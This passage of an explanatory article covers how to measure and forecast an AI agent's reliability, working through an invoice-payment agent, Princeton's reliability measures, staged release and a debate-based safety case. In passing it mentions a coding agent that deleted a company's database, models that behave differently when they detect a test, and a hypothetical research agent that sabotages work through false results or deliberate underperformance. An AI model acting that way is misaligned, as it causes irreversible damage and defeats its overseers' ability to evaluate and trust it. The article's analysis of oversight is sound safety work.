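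Testers can measure recovery by planting faults and counting how many the agent corrects. Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail with a stated probability of 20%, but the testing software itself retried failed calls up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault got past all three retries only 10.5% of the time, so the agent had to deal with one in only about 2% of calls. At least 90% of the planted faults were also explicit failures, such as timeouts, which agents recognise more easily than plausible wrong values. The high scores for fault tolerance, mostly between 0.92 and 1.00, are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would notice a misread amount.

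The company could instead put a wrong amount in the agent's notes on 200 invoices. If the agent corrects 100 of them before payment, the recovery share is probably between 43% and 57%. That estimate may still be too high for the agent's own mistakes, because the agent may well repeat them when it rereads the invoice, whereas it will often notice a planted error.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

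Rabanser and colleagues combined several of these tests in twelve measures of consistency between runs, robustness to altered conditions, predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. The final version of the study, from 2026, covers 15 models released over 24 months. Each agent attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench customer-service tasks five times. The researchers dropped the other 24 τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

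Princeton's main conclusion is that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from the first half of 2026. Princeton reports that each was noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. On τ-bench, reliability improved moderately. The table compares the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability.

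| Measure | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The difference in overall reliability looks small partly because of how it is scored. An agent that usually fails can score well on consistency, since failing every time counts as perfectly consistent. The lowest-ranked agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes and the highest-ranked 0.83. The gap is wider when measured by distance from a perfect score. The highest-ranked agent makes 70% fewer errors than the lowest-ranked, and its reliability score is 58% closer to perfect. More than three quarters of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, so the combined score doesn't show how much the gap varies between its components.

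The measure of consistent outcomes has had other problems. It should equal (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The preprint's formula gave 0 for any task without five identical outcomes, and the researchers corrected it after four readers reported the error. The corrected version still gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but averages 0.2 over samples of five runs.

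The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so each task is worth nearly four percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models may be chance. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one control program per benchmark. Still, they found that most models' confidence on τ-bench was no better than chance at separating right results from wrong ones, which is important for any plan to review doubtful cases.

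They suggest that their measures could have given warning of three well-known failures, including a coding agent that deleted a company's database. But they matched the failures to the measures afterwards, without testing those systems. They also did not follow any agent through months of use, so nobody knows yet how well the scores predict sustained reliability. They recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

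### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

A company usually has many recent invoices but has worked out the correct payment for only a few of them. Some methods try to estimate accuracy from the agent's behaviour on the rest. In *average thresholded confidence*, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, testers choose a confidence cutoff so that the share of old cases above it equals the agent's known accuracy on those cases. If the agent was right on 98% of old invoices, and 98% of them had a confidence above 0.7, the cutoff is 0.7. If only 95% of new invoices are above it, the estimated accuracy is 95%.

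In their tests, mostly on images and text, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It works if the share of doubtful cases changes in step with the share of wrong ones. Other methods compare the answers of several models, assuming that models disagree more where they make more errors. But models with the same outdated knowledge will give the same wrong answer.

No method can work without an assumption of this kind. When the tax rule reverses the right answer for 10% of invoices, the agent's accuracy drops from 98% to about 88%, but the invoices, its answers and its confidence stay the same. Any estimate based only on these must be the same before and after the change, so it will be wrong by at least about five percentage points in one of the two cases.

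A small labelled sample avoids this problem. If the system's true accuracy is 88% and the clerk works out the right payment for 500 random invoices, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure, whatever caused the errors. The unlabelled methods are more useful for warning that something has changed than for replacing these checks.

### From simulated use to full release

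Simulations of long use, such as Vending-Bench and AgingBench, can expose faults that build up over many sessions. For the invoice agent, the company could replay last year's 365,000 invoices in order, with the agent keeping its notes throughout. That would reveal lost notes and seasonal problems, but a replayed supplier can't answer a question or complain about an underpayment. Invented replies may be unrealistic. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

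In *shadow running*, the agent processes live invoices while the clerks still make the payments, and the company compares the agent's decisions with theirs. A month provides the 30,000 trials that the rule of three requires, with real inputs and no risk that the agent makes a wrong payment. Clerks also make mistakes, so someone has to examine each disagreement, and errors that the agent and the clerks share remain hidden. Shadow running also can't reveal errors that occur only when the agent makes the payments itself, such as paying twice because a bank confirmation was lost.

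In a *staged release*, the agent pays a small share of invoices at first. At 1%, it handles ten a day, so even a fault that affected every invoice would cause only ten wrong payments a day. But so few invoices provide little evidence about the error rate. Over 30 days, the company would expect six errors at an error rate of 2% and 12 at 4%. If it stopped the release at 11 or more errors, it would detect the 4% rate only about 65% of the time. If the agent handled 10% of invoices, the company would almost always detect it.

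A stage also has to last long enough for unusual conditions to arise. A software release on 20 August introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, and the first known case came 33 days later. A two-week trial in late August would probably have missed the fault, no matter how carefully Waymo had watched the cars.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to full use. Those minimums should be higher if nobody reviews its work. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

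### The claim that error will not drift past a set level

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The paper argues that training could keep the agent's share of wrong outputs below a level ε′, that the share would not drift past a slightly higher level ε during use, and that the company could tolerate errors at that higher level.

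The second of these claims relies on continued training after release, not on a forecast of how conditions will change. During training, one AI system defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge helps decide the reward. This debate continues during use to evaluate every answer and action, and the developers retrain the agent at regular intervals. If conditions change, training should still push the agent towards correct answers as strongly as before.

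This protects the company only if the possible losses between updates are small. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause and k the number of decisions before the next update. Buhl and colleagues require ρ × k to be small compared with the total value at stake. They measure loss against a system that always does what its developers intend. With perfect feedback, the total loss over T decisions then grows at most in proportion to ρ × k × √T, so four times as many decisions would only double this limit. If a wrong payment could cost up to €5,000 and the company updated the invoice agent every 1,000 invoices, ρ × k would be €5 million, and most companies would not meet the condition.

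The limit need not conflict with the proof by Hanneke and colleagues that steady drift prevents the average error from falling to zero. Limits that grow with √T normally compare a learner with the best fixed rule, which also makes errors if the right answers keep changing. A safety case would therefore have to include the speed of change in ε, or show that the agent can recognise each change from its inputs.

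The feedback also has to stay accurate. If the judges haven't heard about a new tax rule, continued training will reinforce the old one. Buhl and colleagues assume that judges make few systematic errors, and consider this one of the hardest parts of the case to support. They also need proof that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and they don't yet know how to provide it. They think nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and they acknowledge that continued training isn't enough for uses in which a single error could be disastrous.

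### Adding up the invoice example

Adding the separate estimates for the invoice agent gives a rough forecast of its sustained error rate. It gets 2.0% of invoices wrong at release. Changes in the right answers add 0.93 percentage points, even with regular updates, because the corrections are few and late. New kinds of invoice add another 0.3 points. The total is about 3.2%, or 32 wrong payments a day.

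If the three figures are right, this total is an upper estimate, because some invoices may go wrong for two reasons and the 20 errors on the first day may already include some new kinds. It also assumes an update after every checked case. The clerk can then reduce the total by reviewing a quarter of the payments and catching 80% of the errors in them.

| Final review | Remaining error | Sustained reliability |
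|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Random quarter | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Most doubtful quarter | 1.4% | 98.6% |

The last row is probably too favourable because it assumes that the doubtful quarter of invoices contains 70% of the errors. For that to happen, the agent would have to give a correct payment a higher confidence score than a wrong one at least 73% of the time. Only two of the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker reach that level on its tests, and the median is 65%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a median agent's doubtful quarter would contain about 44% of the errors, which would leave 2.1% of payments wrong. Errors from changed rules are especially unlikely to look doubtful. If these errors alone were spread evenly over all invoices, 1.8% of payments would be wrong instead of 1.4%.

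The next table shows which input matters most by giving the result when each one in turn is twice as bad. With the original values and targeted review, the company makes 14 wrong payments a day.

| Input | Original value | Twice as bad | Wrong payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors in the doubtful quarter | 70% | 35% | 23 |
| Errors the clerk catches | 80% | 40% | 23 |
| Error rate at release | 2.0% | 4.0% | 23 |
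| Right answers that change per day | 0.01% | 0.02% | 17 |
| Error from new kinds of invoice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 16 |
| Complexity of the rules to relearn (d) | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The error rate at release and the quality of the review affect the sustained level most. The company can measure the error rate quite accurately before deployment. It can also plant errors to measure what share the clerk catches, but this won't show whether the clerk will catch as many after months of reviewing mostly correct payments. Shadow running would show how well the agent's confidence identifies current errors, but not errors caused by future changes.

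The drift inputs have smaller effects in the table, but the company knows much less about them. A factor of two is a modest error for d, the amount the agent has to relearn. If d were 100 instead of 10, there would be 20 wrong payments a day. The rate of change is uncertain by a factor of about nine even for the past, and the number of new kinds of invoice depends on suppliers that don't exist yet and events that haven't happened yet.

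Suppose the error at release is 2.0%. With the slowest drift that fits the test data, few new kinds of case and a review that works as planned, the company would make about 11 wrong payments a day. With the fastest drift, more new kinds of case, a confidence score that no longer picks out errors and a clerk who catches 40% of them, it would make about 34. Before deployment, the company can therefore forecast a sustained reliability between about 96.6% and 98.9%, provided nothing changes suddenly.

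A sudden change would add to this. If a new tax rule affected 10% of invoices overnight, the agent could make up to 100 more wrong payments a day before review. The year's average would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points if someone noticed and fixed the problem within three days, but by 0.8 if that took 30 days, nearly as much as in a whole year of gradual drift.
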